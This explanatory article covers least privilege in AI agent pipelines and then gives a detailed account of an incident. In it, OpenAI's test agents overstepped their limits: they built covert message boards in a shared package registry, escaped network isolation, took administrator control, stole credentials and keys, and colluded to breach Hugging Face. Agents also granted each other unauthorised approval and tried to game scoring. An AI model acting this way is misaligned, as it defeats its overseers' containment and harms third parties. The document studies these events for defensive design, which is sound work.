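# Least privilege and credential separation in multi-stage AI agent pipelines

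## How authority is held and passed in a pipeline of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools that read files, run commands, query databases and send messages. A multi-stage pipeline splits a job among several agents, often with ordinary programs in between, and the output of one stage becomes the input of the next. A software team might use one stage to read bug reports, another to write the fix, a third to test it and a fourth to publish the new version. An orchestrator, which can be a fixed program or an agent itself, starts the stages and carries data between them.

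The stages need different permissions. Publishing software requires write access to the place users download it from, which a stage that only reads bug reports doesn't need. If each stage has only the permissions its job requires, a fault in the stage that reads strangers' bug reports cannot put a bad version on users' machines. This protection fails when a stage can do things nobody meant to allow, either because it can access another stage's credentials or because a more powerful program will act at its request.

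### Where a stage's authority comes from

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. An agent may use its user's credentials or have its own identity, and either way it gets its authority in one of a few ways. Environment variables are named values that a process receives when it starts and normally passes to every process it launches, so a key put there for one program also reaches that program's children. A key can also be stored in a file, where any process with permission to read the file can get it. Cloud providers attach roles to machines, and code running on such a machine gets the role's permissions. A user can pass on a token from their own login, which carries the user's rights. Finally, a stage can hold no key and call the orchestrator, which makes the request with its own key.

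A single token can grant more access than people expect. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub through a classic personal access token with full repository scope. When a user asks it to summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach.

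*Agyn* (2026) describes a platform that delivers keys and other secrets more carefully. It runs each agent in one container (an isolated environment for a process) and its tool servers in others. Each secret goes only into the container that needs it, and the process that drives the language model gets none. Because the secrets never reach the model, it cannot leak them, but it can still use them through the tool servers. The platform also gives each agent a cryptographic identity at start, so every downstream service can tell which agent is calling.

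This arrangement separates roles that usually coincide in older software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different parties. The service receives a valid credential but usually has no way to determine who wanted the call made.

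*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a small pipeline in which a supervisor program passes each task to a researcher, then a validator, then an executor. All four communicate through one shared record. Only the executor makes real tool calls, and it requires a signed, single-use token bound to the task before it does so. In one experimental condition, a compromised routine replaced the validator and forged approvals. When it had the signing key, it also forged a matching token. Because a valid signature proves only that the signer had the key, the executor also checks each action against its own hand-written list of what the pipeline may do.

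According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents that retry, delegate or resume after a crash can also carry out one user approval several times. Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because each repetition gets a new, valid token. Preventing it required the token issuer to keep a persistent count of how many times each approval had led to an action.

### Least privilege and privilege separation

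The rule behind all this, least privilege, is one of eight design principles that the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and also to have fewer programs to inspect when someone suspects misuse. In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but cannot print a flight's full passenger list. A police request for that list then has to go to the right level of management.

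Privilege separation applies least privilege inside a single program by dividing it into parts with different permissions. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied it to OpenSSH, the widely used program for logging in to remote machines. Previously, the process that handled each network connection ran with the machine's highest privileges until the connection ended, so an attacker could exploit one programming error in it to take control of the whole machine. The redesign split this process into an unprivileged child that handles all network traffic and a small privileged monitor that performs the few operations that need special rights.

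Agent designs have most reason to copy the way the signing work is divided. The server has to prove its identity with a private key. The child cannot read that key, but it can request a signature from the monitor. The monitor has a table of the requests it permits at each phase of the login, some of them only once, and it shuts down if it receives any other request. An attacker who takes over the child can make the permitted requests, which gives some authority but far less than the key would.

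### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Permissions that come from where a program runs are harder to divide. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, which is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, a program that opens a file on a Unix system names the file but presents no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. Similarly, when an agent runs a command on a cloud machine with a powerful role, the command succeeds because of the machine's role.

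A pair of Unix commands in Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, also from 2003, makes the alternative concrete. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two names, and to turn any names the user might type into open files, the program needs all of the user's authority over the file system. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same result, but here the user's shell opens the two files and passes them over already open. The program could do its work with access to those two files and nothing else. (On real Unix systems it still runs with the user's full authority, which it happens not to need.)

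Ambient authority can create a confused deputy, a program that a caller leads into using authority the caller lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify that this write was on the user's behalf. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources" and could not keep the two apart.

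Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in its data as though it were an instruction, as a variant of this problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found, using a token that permitted both actions.

### Effective authority

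A list of permissions is a poor guide to what a stage can do. Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do directly and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including through others. If Alice can read a file and sends Bob copies on request, Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission to read it directly. Parkinson and colleagues similarly define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the deployment to do, whether directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach.

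One can compute this step by step. Start with the permissions P that the stage holds itself. Add the permissions behind every credential that the stage can now read, and every action that some service will now carry out at its request. The additions may bring new credentials and services into reach, so repeat:

E₀ = P

Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ ∪ C(Eₙ) ∪ S(Eₙ)

Here C(E) stands for whatever the credentials readable with E allow, and S(E) for whatever services do for a caller that has E. Each round only adds permissions, and a system has finitely many, so the process stops. The final set is the stage's effective authority. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same repetition in asking whether someone named O'Hara could ever access file X. One must check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on.

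The term S is difficult to estimate. One can assume that any program may do anything in its power for whoever sends it input. This assumption is safe but useless for a pipeline, because bug reports shape the code and the code goes to the tests and then to release, so the first stage would appear to have authority over everything. Miller and Shapiro describe such a bound as giving a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Taking the programs' actual behaviour into account gives a tighter answer, but one that is only as good as our knowledge of that behaviour. That knowledge is good for the OpenSSH monitor, whose privileged code is small enough to inspect closely, but not for a language model. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a check which correctly refuses 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. A reasonable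 convention is to assume that ordinary software does what its code specifies, and that a model reading free text from a stage may do anything its permissions allow.

### Four stages, worked through

Take a company with a pipeline of four stages, each with two permissions. (All four can also read the source code, which the count leaves out.)

- The issue reader can read bug reports and label them.
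- The code writer can push to a work branch and propose a merge into the main code.
- The tester can read private test data and set the test result.
- The release stage can tag a version and publish the package.

In the first, careful version, each stage runs in its own container with its own token. The issue reader passes on only a form with fixed choices for fields such as the component, the kind of error and the version. The tester and the release stage are ordinary programs. The tester runs new code in an inner container that has no token, using tests the code writer cannot edit. The release stage publishes only what a human maintainer has approved. No stage can read another's credential or make another do anything beyond its fixed function. The calculation therefore ends in its first round, with two permissions for each stage.

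The code writer and the tester might instead start from one shared environment that contains both tokens, perhaps because the code writer runs tests as it works. Each can then read the other's token, so each has four permissions. Counting permissions understates the loss, because the code writer can now set the test result for its own code, which the separate tester was meant to prevent.

If that change is undone and the orchestrator instead holds every token, with instructions to run any tool call a stage sends, all four stages have all eight permissions, though none ever sees a key. This is because the orchestrator acts for the stages without checking which one is calling. Even the issue reader, which reads text from strangers, can publish a package. If the orchestrator still holds every token but reliably identifies the caller and has a separate list of allowed calls for each stage, the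 number of permissions per stage falls back to two.

A shared cache can pass authority less conspicuously. Pipelines store downloaded packages and build output so that later runs can reuse them. If the tester saves files to such a cache and the release stage loads and executes them while holding its own token, the files run with the release stage's permissions. The tester's effective authority then rises to four, although no credential has moved. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism also applies here. Designers should minimise what users share, because every shared mechanism is a potential path between them.

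| Stage | Fully separate | Writer and tester share an environment | Orchestrator runs any request | Tester fills release stage's cache | Shared environment and cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reader | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Code writer | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Tester | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Release | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows why the calculation has to be repeated. The code writer starts with two permissions. The shared environment gives it the tester's token, which brings the total to four. That token lets it save files to the cache, which adds the release stage's two permissions. Neither shortcut alone lets the code writer publish anything, so checking them one at a time would miss that the two together do.

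The careful version also depends on that fixed form, because restricting authority includes restricting the data passed between stages. If the issue reader passes a free-text summary instead, then by the convention above the code writer acts for the issue reader, which therefore has four permissions. A team would be tempted to allow this because a free-text summary is more useful.

### Four threats to a separation

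Whether a given separation is good enough depends on what it has to withstand, and at least four threats deserve separate treatment.

In the mildest case, an agent uses more privilege than it needs by mistake, with no attacker involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the eleven used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate ranged from under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, all since superseded, to 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Tool failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool 5 times before trying any ordinary one, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two, even though the failures were temporary faults, such as connection errors, that had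 nothing to do with privilege.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the same tasks on eight models and found that displaying each tool's privilege cut needless use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, though, the label alone mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Labels, instructions and confirmation prompts are suited to mistaken agents because those agents aren't trying to get around them.

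In prompt injection, an adversary chooses text that the agent reads, so a label on a tool does little good if that text tells the agent to pick the tool. Defences tend to filter what the agent reads or keep untrusted text away from the component that holds the privileges. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a long-lived agent that knows the user's personal details and a new, short-lived agent for each task. The short-lived agent gets only the data it needs and deals with the outside world. If hostile text takes control of it, the damage ends with the task. The paper's threat model assumes that the user's own agent and the user's requests are benign.

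That assumption fails for a misbehaving model, one that pursues its task by means its operators did not allow, with or without an attacker. An input filter can't catch this, since the plan forms inside the model. The model may also seek more access by listing its environment variables, trying a token it comes across, or learning which requests the orchestrator will approve. Only limits that hold whatever the model outputs will help. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) starts from nearly that position, with an attacker who may fully control the output of any agent's model. Its goals include ensuring that a hijacked agent never exceeds the authority it was given, that each delegation can only narrow authority, and that a stolen credential is useless on another machine. The paper focuses on injection, but limits of this kind do not depend on why the output is hostile, so they should also apply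 to a misbehaving model. The paper does assume that the token service and the enforcement points are correctly built, so its guarantee does not cover a model capable of finding a flaw in them.

Several copies of one model acting together undermine a different assumption, that the parties who must approve an action are independent. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys held by different people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. They called this "separation of privilege", which is easily confused with the later term "privilege separation". Two copies of a model may not provide this protection, because whatever leads one to propose a bad change may also lead the other to approve it, possibly without any communication between them.

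The calculation must also start from the combined permissions of a group of agents, because the group can do more than its members can individually. For example, suppose agents run both the code writer and the tester in the fully separate pipeline, and the maintainer is replaced by a rule that publishes any proposed merge with a passing test result. Neither agent can publish alone, because the writer cannot set a test result and the tester cannot propose a merge, but together they can publish anything. Adding agents does not in itself solve the problem, since a spawned agent often just becomes another holder of the same authority, as Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, found in several coding tools.

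### Why the right permissions are hard to write down

All of this assumes that someone knows what a stage needs. Teams were bad at this even before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code, which found that 99.8% were over-privileged. This was true even though a workflow is a fixed script, so someone could in principle read it and list what it uses.

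An agent has no fixed script from which to derive its permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy should change again. By then, the agent's context contains text from the issue page, which a stranger may have written, so a policy derived from that context could be one the stranger dictated. Wiping the context first is safe but discards what the agent has learned.

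The permissions an agent needs also change within a single task. Fixing a failed build may begin with reading a log, then require installing a package and changing another repository, with one model choosing each tool based on what it has just seen. A permission set that covers every such path grants more than any one path needs. Starting with a narrow set and requesting each extension puts the burden of deciding on people, who mostly say yes. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to the company's own figure, which Parkinson and colleagues cite.

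Some tokens can only lose permissions as agents pass them along. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design built on such tokens, points out that they prevent a sub-agent from gaining authority but cannot determine which privileges a plain-language request warrants. *CAPMAS* therefore uses a separate step to derive those privileges from the user's words.

Dividing the work into stages makes permissions easier to specify, but it helps more for some jobs than others. The release stage in the example does the same two things every time, so its permissions fit on one line. The code writer's permissions are harder to specify because its job is to do whatever the fix turns out to need.

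## The credential that isolated agents shared in OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI gave permission to install software packages to agents it was training and testing in the first half of 2026. Between May and July, those agents used this permission to exchange messages, then to reach the internet, and eventually to take control of the service that supplied the packages. Along the way, hundreds of them took part in an attack that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most public information about OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published on 26 August 2026.

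OpenAI intended each run (one agent working on one task) to proceed alone and pass nothing to other runs, unlike a stage in a pipeline. This makes the case simpler to analyse than a pipeline, because any authority that passed between runs did so against the design.

### One registry and one credential

Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. The runs that later attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access. Software tasks often need packages that the container lacks, so OpenAI let the runs install them through its own hosted copy of Artifactory, a package registry made by JFrog. Artifactory works as a proxy and a cache. It fetches a requested package from the public source, passes it to the run and keeps a copy for later requests.

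Many runs logged in to the Artifactory registry with the same credential, so it treated them as one user. Separate credentials might have helped less than expected. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of the incident, says that Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. Before other runs deliberately sent any messages, agents could already see in the cache what those runs had been fetching.

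In the effective-authority calculation, each run had one permission, to install packages, and could read only the shared credential. The uncertain term was S, everything a service will do for a caller with that permission. OpenAI designed the environment as if S were only "fetch this package", but the registry could also store files where other runs could read them. It also had an internet connection, which it needed to fetch packages.

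### How the registry became a message board and a way out

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not open. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to make the Artifactory registry fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in the registry. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. From 13 May, other agents probing the registry found notes like this and added their own.

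OpenAI states that the agents built the message board with the shared credentials it had given them for installing packages. None of this messaging required a software flaw. The security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) writes of this arrangement in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that "shared write access to a shared store is a message board".

Reaching the internet did require a flaw, called server-side request forgery, that lets a caller get a server to send a request the caller could not send itself. By 26 May, agents had exploited one in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. This made Artifactory a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it could reach the internet and the runs could not. OpenAI's network rules blocked traffic from a run's container, but the same request from Artifactory looked like the registry's normal traffic.

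A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or what it meant.

### Administrator access and the July cleanup

The evaluation behind the later events was ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full capabilities. Some of the tasks have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board came from those 198.

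On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens to obtain an administrator token. They then created permanent accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the service. The agents had started with a credential for installing packages and now controlled the registry that all these runs relied on. Giving each run its own credential would probably not have prevented this step, since exploiting the flaw seems to have required only a valid login, but it would have let OpenAI identify the run responsible.

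A monitoring tool flagged port scanning the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and to get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. A week later, late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down. The people investigating the outage then found the unauthorised account, the plugins and other signs of an administrator-level compromise.

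On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the registry offline, revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads, blocked the paths with the known flaw and limited the types of request that agents could send. It also started a fresh copy of Artifactory with an empty cache, which erased the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The new arrangement failed almost immediately. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt registry. That afternoon they had a new message board in a different part of the registry, and in the evening an agent stuck on an impossible task started what became the main board. The agents didn't need the credential that OpenAI had removed. According to OpenAI, the registry accepted the requests that created the board without a login. METR found that posting required no more than the minimal permissions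 for installing packages.

On 9 July an agent gained root access to the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, which should have been about as much local control as any run could get. OpenAI's network controls still blocked its attempt to reach the internet from there. The agent then bypassed those controls by going out through the Artifactory registry.

### What removing the credential left in place

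The shared credential had given the runs a common identity. Removing it and blocking the faulty renewal path closed the June route to administrator rights. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous access tokens from the registry that were valid for a year, but tried and failed to raise them to administrator level. Agents did not become administrators again until 13 July, through a different flaw.

The runs still shared a store and an internet connection, which the board and the escape depended on. A service that accepts anonymous requests treats all its callers as one user, much as it would if they shared a credential. Anonymous access is arguably worse, because a shared credential can at least be revoked.

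Agents could use the store to gain authority as well as to pass messages. From 9 July, an agent used another unknown flaw to make Artifactory save its chosen container image under the name of a trusted one, in an attempt to get the target machine in its own task to start from the substitute and run the agent's code. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had loaded the image. The shared cache in the four-stage example offers the same path.

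To keep the service and still separate the runs, OpenAI would have had to either give each run its own login and a storage area hidden from the others, or fill a read-only store in advance with approved packages and disconnect it from the internet. The second option would also remove the confused deputy, because the registry would have no network access for agents to misuse. But agents could not then install a package that nobody had anticipated, which is presumably why OpenAI ran a live proxy.

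The agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July were instances of a research model that OpenAI had been training while the earlier board and internet route were available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of that model's training runs, it found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during training. Wiping the registry deleted the messages, but the model had probably already learned that it was worth searching shared infrastructure for other agents, and replacing credentials and rebuilding servers does not undo that learning.

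### Credentials found by one run and used by others

Using credentials that other people had left exposed was also an old habit by July. In May, agents in training had already found Hugging Face users' tokens on the public internet and used them to look for missing files and to create a repository. What changed in July was that they shared them. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials on the message board for agents in other runs. (METR's account of the same find mentions two working credentials.)

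The next day, agents obtained a production credential from inside Hugging Face, and it was on the board within half an hour. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the evaluation, took a credential like this one from the board and used it to read protected rows of an evaluation dataset. That agent hadn't found the credential itself or broken into anything to get it.

A simple calculation shows how much pooling matters. Suppose that each of 1,200 runs has one chance in a thousand of coming across a useful credential. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

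1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

If the runs were truly isolated, about one on average would get such a credential, and the others would not benefit. With a shared board, there is a 70% chance that every run reading it gets one. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. An event too rare to worry about in a single run becomes likely across all of them, and a shared board gives the result to every run that reads it.

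Pooling also weakened limits unrelated to credentials. Each run was supposed to end when it used up a fixed budget. METR describes how the agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newly launched agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so the work continued past the first agent's limit. The second agent became a coordinator and sent around 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agent records that METR sampled at random, nine showed assignments that came from it directly or through others. Nobody had made this agent an orchestrator, and it had no special permissions. It could direct other runs because they read what it wrote and often complied. The effective-authority calculation was meant to cover this situation through its convention for models that read free text.

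Agents also passed each other approval. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face stopped because its instructions didn't cover an outside company. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join.

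### METR and Redwood's figures, and what they could check

The best estimates come from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never used the board. Few agents on the board resisted. Of 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

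In its first disclosure in July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. In the study, METR concluded instead that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to derive the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore looked for a way to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't perform. The models misbehaved on their own, with no outside attacker involved.

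Three researchers did this work over six days on OpenAI's premises. They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 agent records, which included the models' written reasoning. To check for gaps, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The main counts therefore look reliable for that board and that week.

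The investigation still had serious limits. The researchers couldn't query the main model or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, though OpenAI supplied more data when they asked. They had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught several errors in the agents' work and say they cannot rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the records also contained entries that agents had falsified in small tests. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise.

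The agreed scope left out the events in training, the effectiveness of safeguards, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the planned fixes. The researchers also saw only one agent record from before the July cleanup. The account of how the shared credential worked in May and June, and of what happened on 19 July, therefore comes from OpenAI alone, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

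### The signing key left in the cache

On 13 July, agents used another flaw, in how Artifactory processed one type of package, to run code inside the registry and copy its signing key. Artifactory accepts an administrator token if it is signed with this key. Anyone with the key can therefore create new tokens until the operator replaces the key, even if the old tokens have been revoked.

Agents left the encrypted key, what was needed to decrypt it, and code for making tokens in a part of the cache that anyone in the environment could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these files during a separate evaluation. They used the files to make a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. They didn't need to repeat the 13 July break-in or have any earlier agent still running.

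Through this access, the agents went beyond the registry and became administrators of the cluster, a group of machines managed together. They also reached tokens for OpenAI's cloud identity service, its secrets store and its automated build system. That day agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that potentially exposed part of the internal research infrastructure to the internet. An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's roles eventually led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation. A day later, the company connected the activity to the intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

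OpenAI replaced the registry with an empty one on 6 July, after the first compromise, and dates the theft of the key to a week later. These dates suggest that Horatau is wrong to blame the leftover key on that cleanup. No one at OpenAI seems to have known until 19 July that there was anything new to clean up. A more thorough cleanup on 6 July would not have helped, but a store in which one run could not leave data for another would have.

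A calculation of a run's effective authority must therefore include anything earlier runs left that it can access. A cache connected two runs that took place a week apart on different models, even though they shared no credential and had no contact.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards. OpenAI then required all workloads in this environment to run inside small virtual machines, at first without outbound network access. It blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed the registry from the environment, which it had not done two weeks earlier.

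The longer-term plan applies the same measures more widely. Containers on one machine share its operating-system kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code in one container take over the host, as happened to the machine running Artifactory on 19 July. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, behind separate layers of network control at the sandbox and the cluster. Neither a run nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network boundary. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, even through another service, except through a cached internet-access service that certain workflows need.

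These measures fit the failure well. The second network layer covers the case where the first one fails, and the ban on indirect access addresses the confused deputy problem almost explicitly. Two gaps remain in what OpenAI has published. The cached internet service is again a shared component with a cache, and OpenAI has not explained how it keeps one run's activity hidden from the next. The plan also covers networks, sandboxes, testing and monitoring in some detail, but none of its items describes giving each run its own credential.

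OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these evaluations. It reports that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though an incident is easier to catch after it has been studied. And in June, people did receive an alert and correctly identified the cause, but they let the evaluation continue.

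### A new kind of threat or an ordinary isolation failure

OpenAI and Horatau draw different conclusions from largely the same facts. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in July. In its technical report, it describes the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and tells other organisations to revise their assumptions about attackers. Horatau considers the incident a major operational failure of a familiar type. OpenAI put a shared component with internet access inside the boundary that was supposed to isolate the runs. Browser developers have long assumed that their sandboxes will eventually fail and have planned for it, and Horatau argues that OpenAI did not.

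One way to test the two readings is to check which steps required a new software exploit and which used only what the agents could already access.

| Date | What agents gained | What it depended on | Needed a flaw in the registry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message board | Ordinary use of the shared credential | No |
| 26 May | Internet access | Registry's own connection | Yes |
| 26 June | Administrator access | Shared credential | Yes |
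| 8 July | New message board | Access without a login | No |
| 8 July | Internet access again | Registry's own connection | Yes |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face credentials | Other people's exposed tokens | No |
| 13 July | Signing key | Registry's handling of packages | Yes |
| 19 July | Administrator access again | Key left in a readable cache | No |

Half of these steps needed no flaw in the registry, which supports Horatau, as does the decision to let the evaluation continue in June. The other half did need one, but they all went through one service, and an isolated store with no internet connection would have blocked most of them or made them much less useful. OpenAI's remedies also support Horatau, since virtual machines, layered network controls and the removal of a shared service are standard security engineering.

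But Horatau's reading doesn't account well for the other half of the table. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product, and the rebuilt registry failed within about a day of the evaluations resuming. Plenty of companies run a shared package proxy with a shared login without trouble, because the programs using it aren't searching it for weaknesses. Horatau says that most of what OpenAI presents as capability is a joint product of the model and its environment. That seems right, and it means the same environment may have been tolerable with the models of a year or two earlier.

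Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's first disclosure, and the results allow a partial comparison. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents across 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left them with internet access. A September follow-up added a fourth incident and found no coordination between agents in any of them. Isolation had failed there too, and more simply, but the harm came from single runs working alone. This is consistent with the shared registry having made the difference at OpenAI, but doesn't prove it, because the models and tasks also differed.

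Horatau is more convincing than OpenAI on the cause and the remedy, but OpenAI is right about what has changed for people who design such systems. It had assessed a package-install permission for one run at a time, but about 1,200 runs ended up using it and sharing their discoveries. Designers now also have to treat programs inside the boundary as potential intruders, even when nobody hostile has tampered with them. Discussing the Anthropic cases, the security company Sophos writes that authorising a model to attack one target "does not bound where it goes", so operators should assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their containment prevents it.

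## How one Hugging Face worker led to administrator access

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package registry and began pooling the credentials they found. Their reach within Hugging Face then depended on the permissions it had given its own software. They entered through the dataset server, whose workers open user-uploaded datasets and return sample rows. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to holding administrator rights over clusters that a dataset worker did not need to access.

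Hugging Face's pipeline consisted of ordinary programs, and the intruders were AI agents. The case is still useful to anyone designing an agent pipeline because, once an attacker controls a stage, only that stage's permissions limit the damage, whether the stage is a language model or a file parser.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The timeline covers four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside the company's systems. The accompanying replay counts 17,613 recovered actions, or nearly three a minute on average. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct these actions from its logs. Commercial models refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker,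 so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs within the company.

*Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (trackr.live, 2026), the most detailed outside analysis of the permissions involved, concludes that the agents rarely needed another software flaw after the initial break-in. They did nearly everything with credentials that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept or permissions that someone had already granted.

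### The credentials in the worker's environment

A dataset worker has to read the uploaded file and store its results. Hugging Face gave the workers what they needed through environment variables, which included a fixed database credential, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reports that agents also recovered a production credential for Hugging Face's own services and a working pair of cloud storage keys.

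The process that parsed strangers' files could read all of these. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return its environment variables as data. The agent had not yet run any code on the worker, so a defence that looks only for foreign code would have missed this. Agents soon found a way to run code too, and did so on 41 workers by OpenAI's count. The 16 July disclosure had described both ways in as code execution.

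The worker needed to write to a database, but the code that opened the file didn't need the database credential. The division that Provos and colleagues made in OpenSSH would work well here. One process without credentials could parse the file and pass the rows to a second process, which would hold the credential and accept only rows. A hostile dataset could still produce false rows, but it could not expose a key from the parser's environment.

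### From the worker to the machine

The workers ran on rented cloud machines. Programs on such a machine can get temporary credentials for the machine's role from a local service without presenting credentials of their own, which is a case of ambient authority. The machine needs the role to join its cluster and run its assigned work. Previewing a dataset doesn't seem to require the role, but the workers could reach the local service, so an agent controlling a worker could act as the machine.

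Hugging Face runs its software with Kubernetes, which distributes containers across a cluster of machines. Containers run in small groups called pods, each under a service account with its own permissions, and a central control server allows or refuses every request. OpenAI describes an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol that tried using the machine's identity, which gave little direct access. The agent could read the records of its own machine and pod, but the server refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

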